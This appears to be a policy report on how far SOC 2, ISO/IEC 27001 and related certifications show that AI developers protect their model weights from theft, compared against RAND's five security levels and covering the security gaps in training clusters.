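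### What 25 clean samples prove

A large company may grant access to sensitive systems hundreds of times a year. The audit firm Linford & Co explains that auditors can't always check every case, so they choose a sampling method, a sample size and a failure rate they will tolerate.

Suppose a developer granted access to its weights 400 times last year, and each grant should have had two approvals. The auditor picks 25 grants at random and finds two approvals on every one. If a fraction *f* of all grants lacked proper approval, the chance that a randomly chosen grant is fine is 1 − *f*, and the chance that all 25 are fine is about (1 − *f*)<sup>25</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that the clean sample cannot rule out at 90% confidence, set that chance equal to 10%:

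(1 − *f*)<sup>25</sup> = 0.1, so *f* = 1 − 0.1<sup>1/25</sup> ≈ 0.088.

A perfect result on 25 grants is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8.8%, or some 35 improper grants out of 400. (The formula assumes a very large population. With exactly 400 grants, the limit is 34.)

A sample of 25 is not unusual. *Attribute Sampling* (2011), from an audit guide by the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), says that an auditor who wants 90% confidence, tolerates a 10% failure rate and expects no failures needs 23 items, which HUD rounds up to 25. This is HUD's minimum for requirements of low importance in populations of more than 200. For important requirements, it asks for 95% confidence and at least 35 or 65 items, depending on the tolerable rate. Even if all 65 sampled grants were proper, the failure rate could still be about 4.5%, or 18 improper grants in 400.

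Samples are often smaller. Strike Graph's *SOC 2 Type 2 population and sampling guide*, written by a compliance software vendor for its customers, suggests testing two or three samples for a monthly control, depending on the risk. It gives five as a typical number for a control that operates 25 times a year. If all five pass, the auditor still cannot rule out, at 90% confidence, that the control failed eight of the 25 times.

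These numbers are adequate for many audit purposes. If 3% of a company's expense claims lack a signature, its accounts will still be roughly right, because the harm is roughly proportional to the rate. But a single improper grant of access may be enough for an attacker to steal the weights. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of listed American companies, explains in *AS 2315* that evaluating a sample relates only to how likely the sample is to include failures in proportion to their number. A random sample estimates how common failures are, so it can miss a rare one that an attacker could find by searching.

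| Improper grants among 400 | Chance that 25 random picks include none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 34 | 10% |

An auditor would have to check 360 of 400 grants to have a 90% chance of catching a single improper one, so they might as well check them all. Checking every grant is realistic for access to weights, because a few hundred grants is not many and a developer could have software compare each one with its approvals.

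The list an auditor samples from matters as much as the size of the sample, and HUD tells auditors to check that the list is complete. If the auditor draws 25 approval tickets and checks each for signatures, the test will miss an account that an intruder created without a ticket, and so would a test of every ticket. If the auditor instead samples from the accounts that can read the weights and traces each back to an approval, the sample could include the intruder's account. Readers of a full report can sometimes tell from the description of the test which list the auditor used.

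According to Strike Graph's guide, an automated control typically needs only one sample, because software that refuses one request without a second approval should refuse the next one too. If a developer enforces two-person approval in software, an auditor who inspects the settings and watches one refusal has better evidence than 25 signed tickets would provide. Someone could still have changed the settings during the year, which change management tests help detect. There could also be a way around the software, which the auditor is unlikely to learn about unless someone looks for it. All of this assumes that the auditor carried out the tests, which critics dispute for some SOC 2 reports.

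### OpenAI's audits cover products

OpenAI's published scopes are lists of products. Its SOC 3 report for October to December 2022 covered its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* describes a SOC 2 report for the first half of 2025 on the API and three business versions of ChatGPT. The latest SOC 2 Type 2 report runs from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, so the two cover eighteen months without a gap. The latest report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, and only people with a portal account can read it.

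For the current scope, the portal refers readers to OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), which shows which of eight enterprise products are in scope for SOC 2 Type 2 and two ISO standards. Six are in scope for all three, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding assistant Codex. The list contains no research or training systems.

The audit may still cover the weights in part. The API cannot run without weights, so some copies must sit inside the audited system or next to it. Some safeguards, such as background checks and controls on staff laptops, may also be the same for researchers as for other employees. If so, an auditor who tests them for ChatGPT Enterprise also learns something about how they apply to the people who train the models.

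A SOC 2 description generally covers a system that serves customers, which a training cluster does not. METR's report, for example, includes its production platform but excludes developers' sandboxes, non-production accounts, and anything that supports the service only indirectly. With a similar boundary, an AI developer's newest model would stay outside the audit until the company released it, so the audit might miss the weights a rival state would most want. Of RAND's five settings in which weights need protection, a product audit fits the public service well but fits training, research and internal use badly.

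### Carving out the cloud

Even within the chosen system, a company can leave its suppliers' work out of the audit. The AICPA calls such a supplier a subservice organisation and offers two ways to treat it. Under the inclusive method, the system description and the audit cover the supplier's relevant controls. Under the carve-out method, the company names the supplier and lists the types of control it expects the supplier to have, but the audit excludes the supplier's controls. According to the AICPA's guide for auditors, as quoted by Unified Compliance, the auditor evaluates the types of control the company expects. The auditor does not test whether the supplier operates them.

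ANS carved out Microsoft's Azure cloud, and METR carved out Amazon Web Services (AWS). Both auditors judged the company's controls adequate on the condition that the cloud provider's controls are also in place. For the access criterion on restricting physical access to data centres, METR lists no control of its own and refers the reader to AWS.

ANS and METR expect only physical controls from their cloud providers. ANS expects Microsoft to take measures such as checking in visitors, reviewing who may enter and guarding the building, while METR expects AWS to secure its data centres and destroy old equipment. But METR also relies on AWS software to store its data and manage permissions, and METR's list of expected controls does not mention that an intruder could take control of that software without entering a building.

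Carving out a cloud provider, which means excluding its controls from the report, is normal and often sensible. METR could not practically have its own accountant inspect Amazon's data centres, so it reviews AWS's SOC 2 report every year instead. A customer who wants to assess all the relevant controls also needs the AWS report, and has to check that it covers the services METR uses and the relevant months. This matters for AI developers because they keep so many of their weights on rented chips.

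ANS's opinion also assumes that its customers meet certain responsibilities, such as reporting compromised accounts immediately. When an AI developer rents computing from a cloud provider, the developer is the customer. A clean report on the provider may therefore assume that the developer has protected its accounts, while a clean report on the developer assumes that the provider has protected its machines. Both companies can have clean reports and still leave a weakness unaddressed because each expects the other to deal with it.

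The AICPA's SOC for Cybersecurity examination, which is meant for general readers, could suit model weights better than SOC 2. Management must describe all the controls in its security programme, including those that suppliers operate, according to *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*. The company sets its own security objectives, and the AICPA lets it limit the examination to a particular type of information. A developer could therefore commission an examination of its weights, wherever they are, and write an objective that names the attackers it means to stop. The accountant would then need the results of an attempt to steal the weights, because inquiry, observation, inspection and re-performance cannot show whether those attackers would fail.

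## What an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate tests

An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor mainly examines how a company decides which controls it needs, whereas a SOC 2 auditor tests the controls meant to keep the company's promises. People inside and outside an organisation can use the current edition of ISO/IEC 27001 to assess whether the organisation can meet its "own information security requirements" (ISO/IEC, 2022). A certificate confirms that a company has a repeatable way of finding and dealing with risks, but it does not show how capable an attacker the company could withstand.

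### From scope to statement of applicability

The company first sets the scope of its management system. The scope can be the whole organisation or only certain functions or sections of it, according to ISO/IEC 27006-1, the rulebook for certifiers (ISO/IEC, 2024). The company chooses the scope itself, but it has to consider how the work covered depends on other organisations. Within that scope, it must meet every requirement in clauses 4 to 10 of the standard, which include leadership, planning, internal audits and correcting faults.

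Next, the company assesses its risks. It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, then identifies how information within the scope could leak, be corrupted or become unavailable. For each risk, the company names an owner, estimates the consequences and the "realistic likelihood", and compares the result with its criteria. The method must give consistent results when repeated, but ISO/IEC prescribe no scoring scale, list of attackers or maximum level of acceptable risk.

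The company then decides how to treat each risk. It can stop the risky activity, make the harm less likely or less severe, share the risk with someone else, or keep it, which the rulebook for certifiers calls "retaining the risk by informed choice". If it decides to reduce a risk, it can design controls itself or take them from any source. It must then compare its controls with Annex A to make sure it has not overlooked anything necessary. The 2022 edition of Annex A lists 93 controls (37 organisational, 8 about people, 14 physical and 34 technological), none of which is compulsory in itself.

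The company records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which lists every control it considers necessary, the reason for including it, and whether it is in place yet. The company must also justify leaving out any control in Annex A. This requirement is stricter than SOC 2, under which a company can skip the AICPA's points of focus without explaining why.

Like the SOC 2 criteria, many Annex A controls let the company decide how strict to be. For example, staff must grant and remove access rights according to the company's own policy, and background checks should be proportional to the sensitivity of the information and the perceived risks. Annex A also includes a control for collecting and analysing information about threats, and a developer that adopts it would struggle to explain why its risk assessment didn't mention state hackers.

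Finally, the owner of each risk approves the treatment plan and accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after treatment. Every certified organisation accepts some residual risk, because no set of controls removes all risk.

### The audit cycle

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, according to ISACA's *Vendor Selection for ISO 27001:2013 Certification*, the auditors check the company's policies, procedures, risks and objectives against the standard and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they evaluate whether the company has put its information security management system into practice and whether the system works.

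The final draft of the rulebook (ISO/IEC, 2023) requires every auditor to know about information security and risk assessment. The team as a whole must understand the Annex A controls and the technical side of the client's business, and be able to trace signs of a security incident back to the responsible part of the management system. These are skills for examining a security programme, and a team could have all of them without being able to break into a well-defended network.

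A certificate lasts three years. The auditors return in each of the two years after certification for a lighter surveillance review. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, they test clauses 4 to 10 but only a sample of the Annex A controls. They also follow up on faults from the previous audit. A fuller audit renews the certificate for another three years. Between visits, the company must repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and after any significant change. For an AI developer, training a much more capable model should count as a significant change.

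The length of the audit depends mainly on how many people work for the organisation. *Typical ISO 27001 certification costs*, by the compliance consultancy IT Governance, reproduces the table from the 2015 edition of the rulebook. For 876 to 1,175 people, the initial audit takes 18.5 audit days, with a minimum of 12.9. The 2024 edition changed some of the rules on audit time. The International Accreditation Forum lists changes for people who do identical work, extensions of scope and companies with several sites (IAF, 2024). It doesn't list a new table, so 18.5 days is probably still about right. Schellman, a certification firm, says a surveillance review takes about a third of the initial time and a renewal about two-thirds.

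| Audit of a firm with about 1,000 staff | When | Audit days |
|---|---|---|
| Initial audit, stages 1 and 2 | Before the first certificate | 18.5 (minimum 12.9) |
| Surveillance review | In each of the next two years | About 6 |
| Renewal | Every third year | About 12 |

If the auditors worked eight-hour days and spent the whole initial audit on Annex A, they would have about 1.6 hours for each of the 93 controls. That is enough time to read a procedure, interview the person in charge and inspect some records, but not to look for an unknown flaw in the software that stores the weights. Audit time grows slowly with the size of the firm. A firm of 100 people needs 12 days, and one with ten times as many staff needs only about 50% more. Schellman counts only the employees in scope, so a company that leaves its research staff out of scope gets a shorter audit.

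### A theft risk that the developer accepts

Suppose a developer includes all its model weights and its training systems in the scope. The developer scores the likelihood and consequences of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. Its criteria require staff to reduce any risk that scores above 12 to a score of 12 or less, unless the chief executive accepts the risk in writing for up to a year.

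| Risk | Initial score | Decision | Remaining score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals steal the weights | 4 × 5 = 20 | Require two approvals for access and limit outgoing data | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| A foreign intelligence service steals the weights | 3 × 5 = 15 | The chief executive accepts the risk for a year | 3 × 5 = 15 |

The security team thinks the new controls would barely slow an intelligence service. Stopping one might require moving the weights to an isolated network, which would delay the next model by many months, so the chief executive signs a statement accepting the remaining risk.

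The auditors find that the developer identified the risk, assigned it an owner, scored it by the usual method, compared it with the criteria and obtained the right signature. They also sample the two-person approvals and find them in order. They therefore have no nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement) to report, and the developer keeps its certificate. A year later the chief executive can sign the acceptance again, because the standard does not limit how often a company may renew one.

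The auditors could object if nobody had signed off on the risk, if the criteria ruled out accepting such a high score, or if the developer had scored the likelihood as 1 without any basis. They could also have grounds to object if a law or contract required stronger protection. But these objections concern whether the developer followed its own rules and obligations, and the auditors cannot fail it simply for tolerating more risk than they would.

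The decision would appear in the risk treatment plan and the risk owner's signed acceptance. The developer must keep records of its risk treatment but need not publish them. The statement of applicability would list the two-person approvals and the limits on outgoing data, but it need not include the risk that the chief executive accepted. The certificate itself would contain even less detail. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* for Microsoft, for example, cites the statement of applicability only by its version number.

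A developer can accept this risk in good faith. RAND described its highest security level as not currently possible, so an honest developer may have to record that it cannot yet stop the strongest states. Anthropic has publicly excluded some state attackers from its claims while holding an ISO 27001 certificate, and the two are compatible. The hypothetical developer also went beyond the standard's requirements by putting its training systems in scope. If it had left them out, its risk assessment might not have covered the theft of an unreleased model from those systems.

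### OpenAI's scope statement

OpenAI announced on its trust portal that its certificate covers a management system that conforms to ISO/IEC 27001:2022 "for OpenAI's API, ChatGPT Enterprise, and ChatGPT Edu services". By July 2026, OpenAI had added Codex and its versions of ChatGPT for healthcare and teachers to the list. The list doesn't include research and training systems, and neither does the scope of OpenAI's SOC 2 audit. Anthropic lists its ISO 27001 certificate on a page about its commercial products.

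A scope statement can include more than a list of services. Microsoft's certificate covers Azure and other online services "including their development, operations, and infrastructure". An AI developer could include model training and weight storage in its scope, and anyone reading the certificate could then see that the auditors had examined how the developer manages those systems.

OpenAI's portal also describes its products as "ISO 27001, 27017, 27018, and 27701 certified", a common shorthand that certifiers warn against. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2024) for Anthology, an education software company, states that it does not imply that any product, process or service is certified, even one within the certificate's scope. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* for the telecoms company Lumen does not authorise labels on products either. OpenAI's announcement is more accurate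 because it refers to a management system. The portal also lists a statement of applicability. A customer who obtains it can check which controls OpenAI considers necessary, but probably not which risks it has accepted.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and CSA STAR Level 2 add

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same kind of management system to the responsible development and use of AI. ISO/IEC (2023) require an organisation to assess and treat its AI risks and to assess the impact of its AI systems. They also expect it to have processes for managing concerns such as fairness, transparency, data quality, safety and security. Security is one topic among many, and in the contents list of Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) it appears tenth or later among the possible objectives in an annex. NIST, the US standards agency, shows in a comparison with its own AI framework that the standard also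 has controls for documenting data, tools and computing resources. Good records of these might help a developer keep track of where copies of its weights are. A developer could also make preventing weight theft an objective of the system, but the certificate alone is not evidence that it has.

For CSA STAR Level 2, auditors combine ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 with the Cloud Security Alliance's own catalogue of cloud controls, according to its *Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk (STAR)*. The cloud controls are somewhat relevant to weight theft, because developers keep many copies of their weights in the cloud, but the combined audit still does not define an attacker or include an attempted theft. Readers also need to check which audit a Level 2 label refers to, because the Alliance's newer scheme for AI services, described in its *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*, includes a Level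 2 that a company can reach through ISO/IEC 42001 instead. In March 2026 the public registry showed Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate under the heading "STAR Level 2". By December the same certificate, dated October 2025, was a "partner entry" in the Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025).

### The case for a flexible standard

Defenders of ISO/IEC 27001 can reply that its flexibility is a strength, because a company with dangerous enemies can name them in its risk assessment, set a very low tolerance for risk and adopt controls far stricter than anything in Annex A. *How to handle artificial intelligence threats using ISO 27001*, a guide from the consultancy Advisera, lists data theft and model extraction among those threats. OpenAI says its own risk framework combines principles aligned with ISO 27001 and considerations specific to AI.

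Developers can also draw on ISO/IEC 27090, guidance on attacks against AI systems, including model theft, which ISO and the IEC published in October 2026. *ISO/IEC 27090*, an overview on the specialist website ISO27001security, says the guidance offers about a page of advice on each threat and criticises it for largely disregarding insiders. This gap is serious for a developer worried about a bribed employee, who can fill it with controls from elsewhere.

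If the invented developer's criteria had not allowed its chief executive to accept a score of 15, the developer would have had to build the isolated network, reduce the risk another way, or not train the model. The auditors would then have checked that the network existed and that staff ran it as planned. Management would have had to evaluate whether the system was effective, and could have hired skilled attackers to find out. The same standard can therefore support security as strong as is technically possible.

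This is a good defence of the standard as a tool for managing security, but it does not make the certificate better evidence for outsiders. The developer that accepted the risk and the developer that built the isolated network could hold identically worded certificates. To show the difference, a developer would have to publish the attackers it named, its criteria for accepting risk and the major theft risks it has accepted. It might hesitate to tell foreign intelligence services that it does not expect to keep them out, but Anthropic's public exclusions show that a developer can disclose this without describing its weaknesses.

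## RAND's security levels and the compliance standards they name

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, starts from the attackers, whereas an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate does not identify which attackers a company expects to stop. The report describes five classes of attacker, 38 routes they could take to the weights, and five levels of security, each with a list of safeguards. For the top three levels, it also names existing US government security standards. It mentions neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001, even in the long appendix that details the safeguards.

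### Five attackers and five levels

RAND calls the strength of an attack its operational capacity and grades it from OC1 to OC5 by the number of people involved, their skill, the time and money they spend, and what they already have when they start. A system at security level 1 (SL1) can likely thwart OC1 attacks, one at SL2 can likely thwart OC2 attacks, and so on. RAND describes SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations.

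| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of one operation | What RAND's safeguards draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and untargeted attacks by better hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Ordinary good practice, with internal reviews |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Industry best practice applied everywhere, with an outside review and penetration test |
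| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | NIST SP 800-171 and, later, CMMC Level 3 |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | OC5: the top-priority operations of the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information |

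Each level includes all the safeguards of the levels below it.

An OC4 operation amounts to 100 years of skilled work, or more than 20,000 working days, whereas the first ISO 27001 audit of a firm with about 1,000 staff takes around 18.5 days. RAND thinks the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a state could direct one at an AI developer without making it a national priority.

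RAND's single scale puts criminal gangs and disgruntled employees in the same category, OC3, although they call for partly different defences. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, and its SL3 list combines the safeguards for both. A developer that had defended only against the gangs would not have reached SL3. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, for example, excludes insiders who can access the systems that process the weights, whereas OC3 includes senior members of the research team.

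### How RAND built the levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts: 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, six national security officials, six prominent figures in the security industry, and two specialists in insider threats. The company staff knew the real systems, but they also had a stake in how much security counts as enough.

The researchers first listed the attack routes. They included a route if they found evidence that someone had used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts testified that attackers had used it in secret.

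The experts then helped score how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each score covers a 20-point range in the chance that a single operation succeeds, from at most 20% for a 1 to more than 80% for a 5. The target is an average technology company with roughly SL1 security. Success means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily stealing them.

RAND showed the experts its tentative scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where they could debate the scores in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the final scores are rough estimates of the middle of expert opinion rather than calculated averages.

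RAND generally put the safeguards against an attack route in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that route. Bribing an employee scored 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, and an insider-threat programme appears at SL3. Planting a job candidate scored 1 up to OC3 and 3 for OC4, and much stricter staff vetting appears at SL4. RAND did not always follow this rule. Finding a less secure copy of the data scored 2 even for amateurs (OC1), but the first safeguard aimed at stray copies of the weights appears at SL2.

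The cut-off is fairly lenient on defenders. A route with a 15% chance of success would score 1 and might not trigger any safeguards at that level, but an adversary who made five independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance should be lower, because the scores assume an SL1 target and a better-defended developer has other obstacles in place.

### The government standards that RAND names

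NIST SP 800-171 is a set of security requirements for contractors that hold "controlled unclassified information", meaning government information that is sensitive but not classified. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is a US Department of Defense programme for contractors that handle the same kind of information. Its highest level, Level 3, is meant to protect that information from advanced persistent threats, which are skilled attackers who stay inside a network for a long time. The Department was still defining the Level 3 requirements when RAND wrote, so RAND listed them as a future addition. RAND expected them to help against persistent attackers who do not work for a state, and placed them at SL3 rather than SL4.

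The FedRAMP scheme for cloud services has several sets of requirements, and High is the strictest. "Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information" is intelligence that people may see only if they have a high clearance and have been admitted to a particular compartment. They handle it in rooms built to resist eavesdropping. RAND refers readers to the published specifications for these rooms and advises them to ask the government for the rest.

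RAND calls for the safeguards in each standard but does not require certification. It accepts an equivalent of NIST SP 800-171 and says that its citation of CMMC is not meant to imply any compliance process. A developer at SL4 does not necessarily need FedRAMP certification, and one at SL5 does not need government accreditation.

These standards also make up a small part of each level. SL3 adds about 40 safeguards to those of SL2, two of which are the NIST and CMMC requirements. FedRAMP High is one of about 40 additions at SL4, and protection fit for Top Secret compartmented information is one of 17 at SL5. A contractor that met every requirement of NIST SP 800-171 would still need to implement most of the safeguards that SL3 adds.

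At SL4, RAND lists FedRAMP High alongside two safeguards that test whether data can get out. One is software, installed beside the weights, that constantly tries to send data to the internet. The other is a team that searches for creative ways to get data out. Many Secret and Top Secret networks run the automated test, even though they should have no internet connection. One expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred on such networks about 300 times a year. Even organisations that follow some of the strictest rules evidently still need to test whether those rules work.

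US intelligence agencies, which work under those rules, have suffered severe breaches too, so compliance with strict rules is not enough evidence that a state attacker would fail. The rules may still be useful, since these agencies face the strongest attackers in the world and might have lost far more without them.

RAND does not explain why it left out SOC 2 and ISO 27001. A plausible reason is that both let a company choose many of its own controls, so naming them would not have specified what a security team should build. RAND's closest requirement, at SL2, is that an accredited outside organisation review the system and conduct a penetration test before anyone considers it secure. A SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audit could supply part of the review, but neither necessarily includes the penetration test.

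### SL3 compared with the two audits

SL3 is the most useful level for comparison because the security assessments reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below it. The table compares eight SL3 safeguards with what the two audits examine.

| RAND's safeguard at SL3 | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use the weights only through interfaces that make copying hard | The auditor tests the interfaces if management lists them as a control | The auditor may examine them if the company decided it needs them |
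| At most 100 people have flexible access with limited output, 50 have direct access on an isolated network, and 20 can make copies | The auditor samples approvals, but the criteria set no maximum | The company follows its own access policy |
| Staff install critical updates within two days on their devices and seven on production systems | The company sets the schedule | The company sets the schedule |
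| An insider-threat programme includes background checks for everyone and new screening every six months for people with access to the weights | The auditor can confirm that checks took place | Annex A includes background checks in proportion to the risk |
| An elite outside team attacks the system, with substantial funding and inside knowledge | Optional; the auditor can read the team's report | Optional |
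| Two independent layers of defence protect the weights | No such requirement | No such requirement |
| The security team has at least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger, and experience of state-level attackers | No minimum size | No minimum size |
| The company keeps a register of its security risks | The company must assess its risks | Risk assessment is compulsory and central to the audit |

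The audits are most informative about the insider programme and the risk register. RAND cites a Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Staff need to know what to report and to whom, and an auditor can check training records and trace how past reports were handled. Anthropic has published that 5.2% of its staff work in security and related roles, which would put it just above RAND's minimum for team size if both count the same roles.

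The restricted interfaces are harder to judge from an audit report. RAND suggests three ways to build them. The first is to let staff use only services that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as one that accepts and returns text. A service that returned a single weight on request would fail, because a thief could call it repeatedly to collect them all. The second is to let researchers run any code in a secure environment that restricts how much data comes out. The third is an isolated network in a room where nobody may carry storage devices in or out. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and studying models fits none of these, since it gives the user full access to the weights.

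With the second option, security depends on the exact limit. RAND suggests allowing each researcher one gigabyte a month, with at most 50 accounts. It also advises developers to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, because a thief could get good performance from a compressed copy or perhaps from only part of the model. On that assumption, someone stealing a one-terabyte model would need about 100 gigabytes. Extracting that much would take more than eight years through one hijacked account, but two months through all 50. If the developer instead limited total output to 1% of the weights a year, another of RAND's examples, the theft would take ten years however many accounts the thief controlled. An auditor could report that an output limit "operated effectively" in any of these cases, so a reader would need to know what the limit was.

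Of SL3's requirements, the outside attack team would add the most to a certificate. RAND wants the team's members to be able to simulate the relevant attackers and to have a record of finding and exploiting flaws. The developer gives them the system's design, its source code and an employee's credentials to find out what an insider could do. They also get any other access they request if it lets them test a different part of the system. This is far more demanding than the commercial penetration test that often accompanies a SOC 2 report.

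### Why strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another

RAND sorts its 38 attack routes into nine categories, including stolen credentials, physical break-ins, suppliers and human spies. Each category can offer a separate path to the weights, so extra spending on one does not make up for a gap in another.

Suppose an attacker tries one path from each of the nine categories, and that the attempts are independent. If *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>9</sub> are the chances of success, the chance that at least one path works is

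1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p*<sub>9</sub>).

Suppose the developer has cut an attacker's chance of success to 1% in each of eight categories but has neglected its suppliers, where the chance is 50%. The overall chance of theft is then about 54%. Cutting the chance in each of the eight strong categories to 0.1% would lower the overall chance only to about 50%, while bringing suppliers up to the current standard of the other eight would lower it to about 9%.

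Thieves who exposed the financial information of 110 million customers of Target, an American retailer, got in through its heating and air-conditioning contractor. Such cases are a problem for audits because an attacker may need only one failed control, and a report can be clean overall despite that failure.

By contrast, adding layers of defence on the same path lowers the risk, because the attacker has to get through all of them. If two layers each have a 10% chance of failing and their failures are independent, both will fail only 1% of the time. Failures are often not independent, though. For example, if both layers rely on the same login system, an attacker who takes over that system gets through both.

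RAND counts a layer as independent only if the security team believes it would hold after every other layer had completely failed. Reviewers and attack teams have to test each layer separately, and RAND treats the failure of any one layer as a failure of the whole system's security. RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because stronger attackers have more unknown software flaws to use, and defences that would stop an attacker with two of these flaws may not stop one with 50.

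### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about the safeguards for SL1 and SL2. For SL3, some wanted a slightly higher or lower standard, and others wanted to add or remove a few items. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5, where opinions ranged from the view that the SL3 safeguards would be enough against every attacker to the view that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation.

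Auditors issuing a future certificate at the higher levels could check, for example, whether a developer had installed everything on RAND's SL4 list, but the experts do not agree that the list would stop the attackers it is meant for. RAND also thinks its scores could underestimate the threat, because few top-level state attacks become public.

The experts also disagreed about particular safeguards. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer reduces the number of people who can access them to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Some considered limits on output extremely useful and cheap, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive. Many believed that honeypots, decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them, do not work, although RAND included them at SL3.

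There was overwhelming agreement on the value of confidential computing and the importance of modern, well-built security foundations. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data while a chip is working on it, but in 2024 it was not yet ready for large-scale use on AI chips. Good security foundations let a security team see what is happening on its systems, control it, and respond when something goes wrong.

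The best argument in RAND's report for taking SOC 2 and ISO 27001 seriously is that they agree with the report on the foundations of security. Both audits examine how a company manages access, updates, monitoring and incidents, and a security team that does these things badly will struggle to operate anything more advanced. A clean audit of the systems that hold the weights would be relevant evidence at every level, though it would cover a smaller share of what the developer needs as the levels rise.

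### How developers use the levels now

RAND intended the levels to give companies and policymakers a shared way to discuss how much protection security measures actually provide, and others have since drawn on them. Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels to its safety framework in February 2025. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the data centres that train AI, is named after RAND's top level.

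RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scheme by defining five similar levels for the techniques that developers use to build better models. It identifies 44 attack routes and renames the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, where W stands for weights. A developer might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its techniques, so a developer that claims to have reached "level 4" now has to say which asset it means.

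Anthropic's industry-wide recommendation of roughly SL4 also covers models that could automate the work of large research teams. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that the company does not promise to meet such recommendations alone because it could fall behind if competitors do not match some commitments. Anthropic thinks falling behind would be bad for safety.

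Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends SL4 for models that can fully automate its AI research teams, again on the condition that the whole field does the same. It recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress. For models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, it recommends its own level, "2+", which is SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model, but argues that automated defences could limit the damage from a theft and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much.

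Google has adopted the aims of RAND's levels but not the lists of safeguards, quoting RAND's caution that the lists are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Google reads RAND fairly, but this approach leaves each company to decide which measures amount to SL3, so two companies could claim the same level with quite different defences. Google may also judge its security adequate below the recommended level, for instance if its security matches what other developers apply to similar models. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, praises the new 2+ level but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

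## Standards for AI training clusters

A training cluster is a data centre full of AI chips that work together as one computer. A new model's weights can spend weeks or months there before any customer uses the model. In *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, examined how well ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2, the Cloud Security Alliance's lists of controls and several NIST documents fit a data centre that has one owner, serves no outside customers and trains frontier models. It found that the most widely used standards were not designed with AI training in mind, but that they work well in ordinary offices and data centres and many of their controls still apply to AI.

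### Six gaps

Security teams usually inspect traffic at the edge of a network, where a firewall can examine it, but most of the traffic in a training cluster stays inside. At each training step, the chips calculate how the weights should change and must combine their results before the next step. These results, called gradients, contain one number for every weight, so a transfer as large as the whole model, which would be alarming at the edge of the network, is routine inside it. The machines also read and write one another's memory directly, bypassing the operating system and any security software that runs on it. According to NVIDIA, which sells much of this equipment, its InfiniBand networks check access keys in hardware and can restrict which machines communicate. This should keep out machines that are not involved in the training, but an attacker who takes over a machine that is involved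 also gets its keys.

Most servers also contain a small second computer, the baseboard management controller, which administrators use to restart and repair the server remotely. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) explain in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, that the controller runs independently of the server's operating system and can change start-up settings or install firmware (the software built into a device). An attacker who reached the network that links these controllers could take over much of the cluster. Cybersecurity News describes a flaw, disclosed in March 2025, that let attackers bypass the login on one maker's controllers. In June 2025 it reportedly became the first flaw of its kind on the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. An auditor who samples accounts on the servers could easily miss the separate accounts on the controllers.

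Firmware also runs on the AI chips, network cards and switches. Malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk. Ordinary standards expect a company to vet its suppliers, which works best if the company can switch to another one. But few companies make the key AI components, so a developer may have to buy chips even from a supplier that gives a poor answer to a security questionnaire. AI data centres also depend on some components made in China, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* by IAPS, another think tank.

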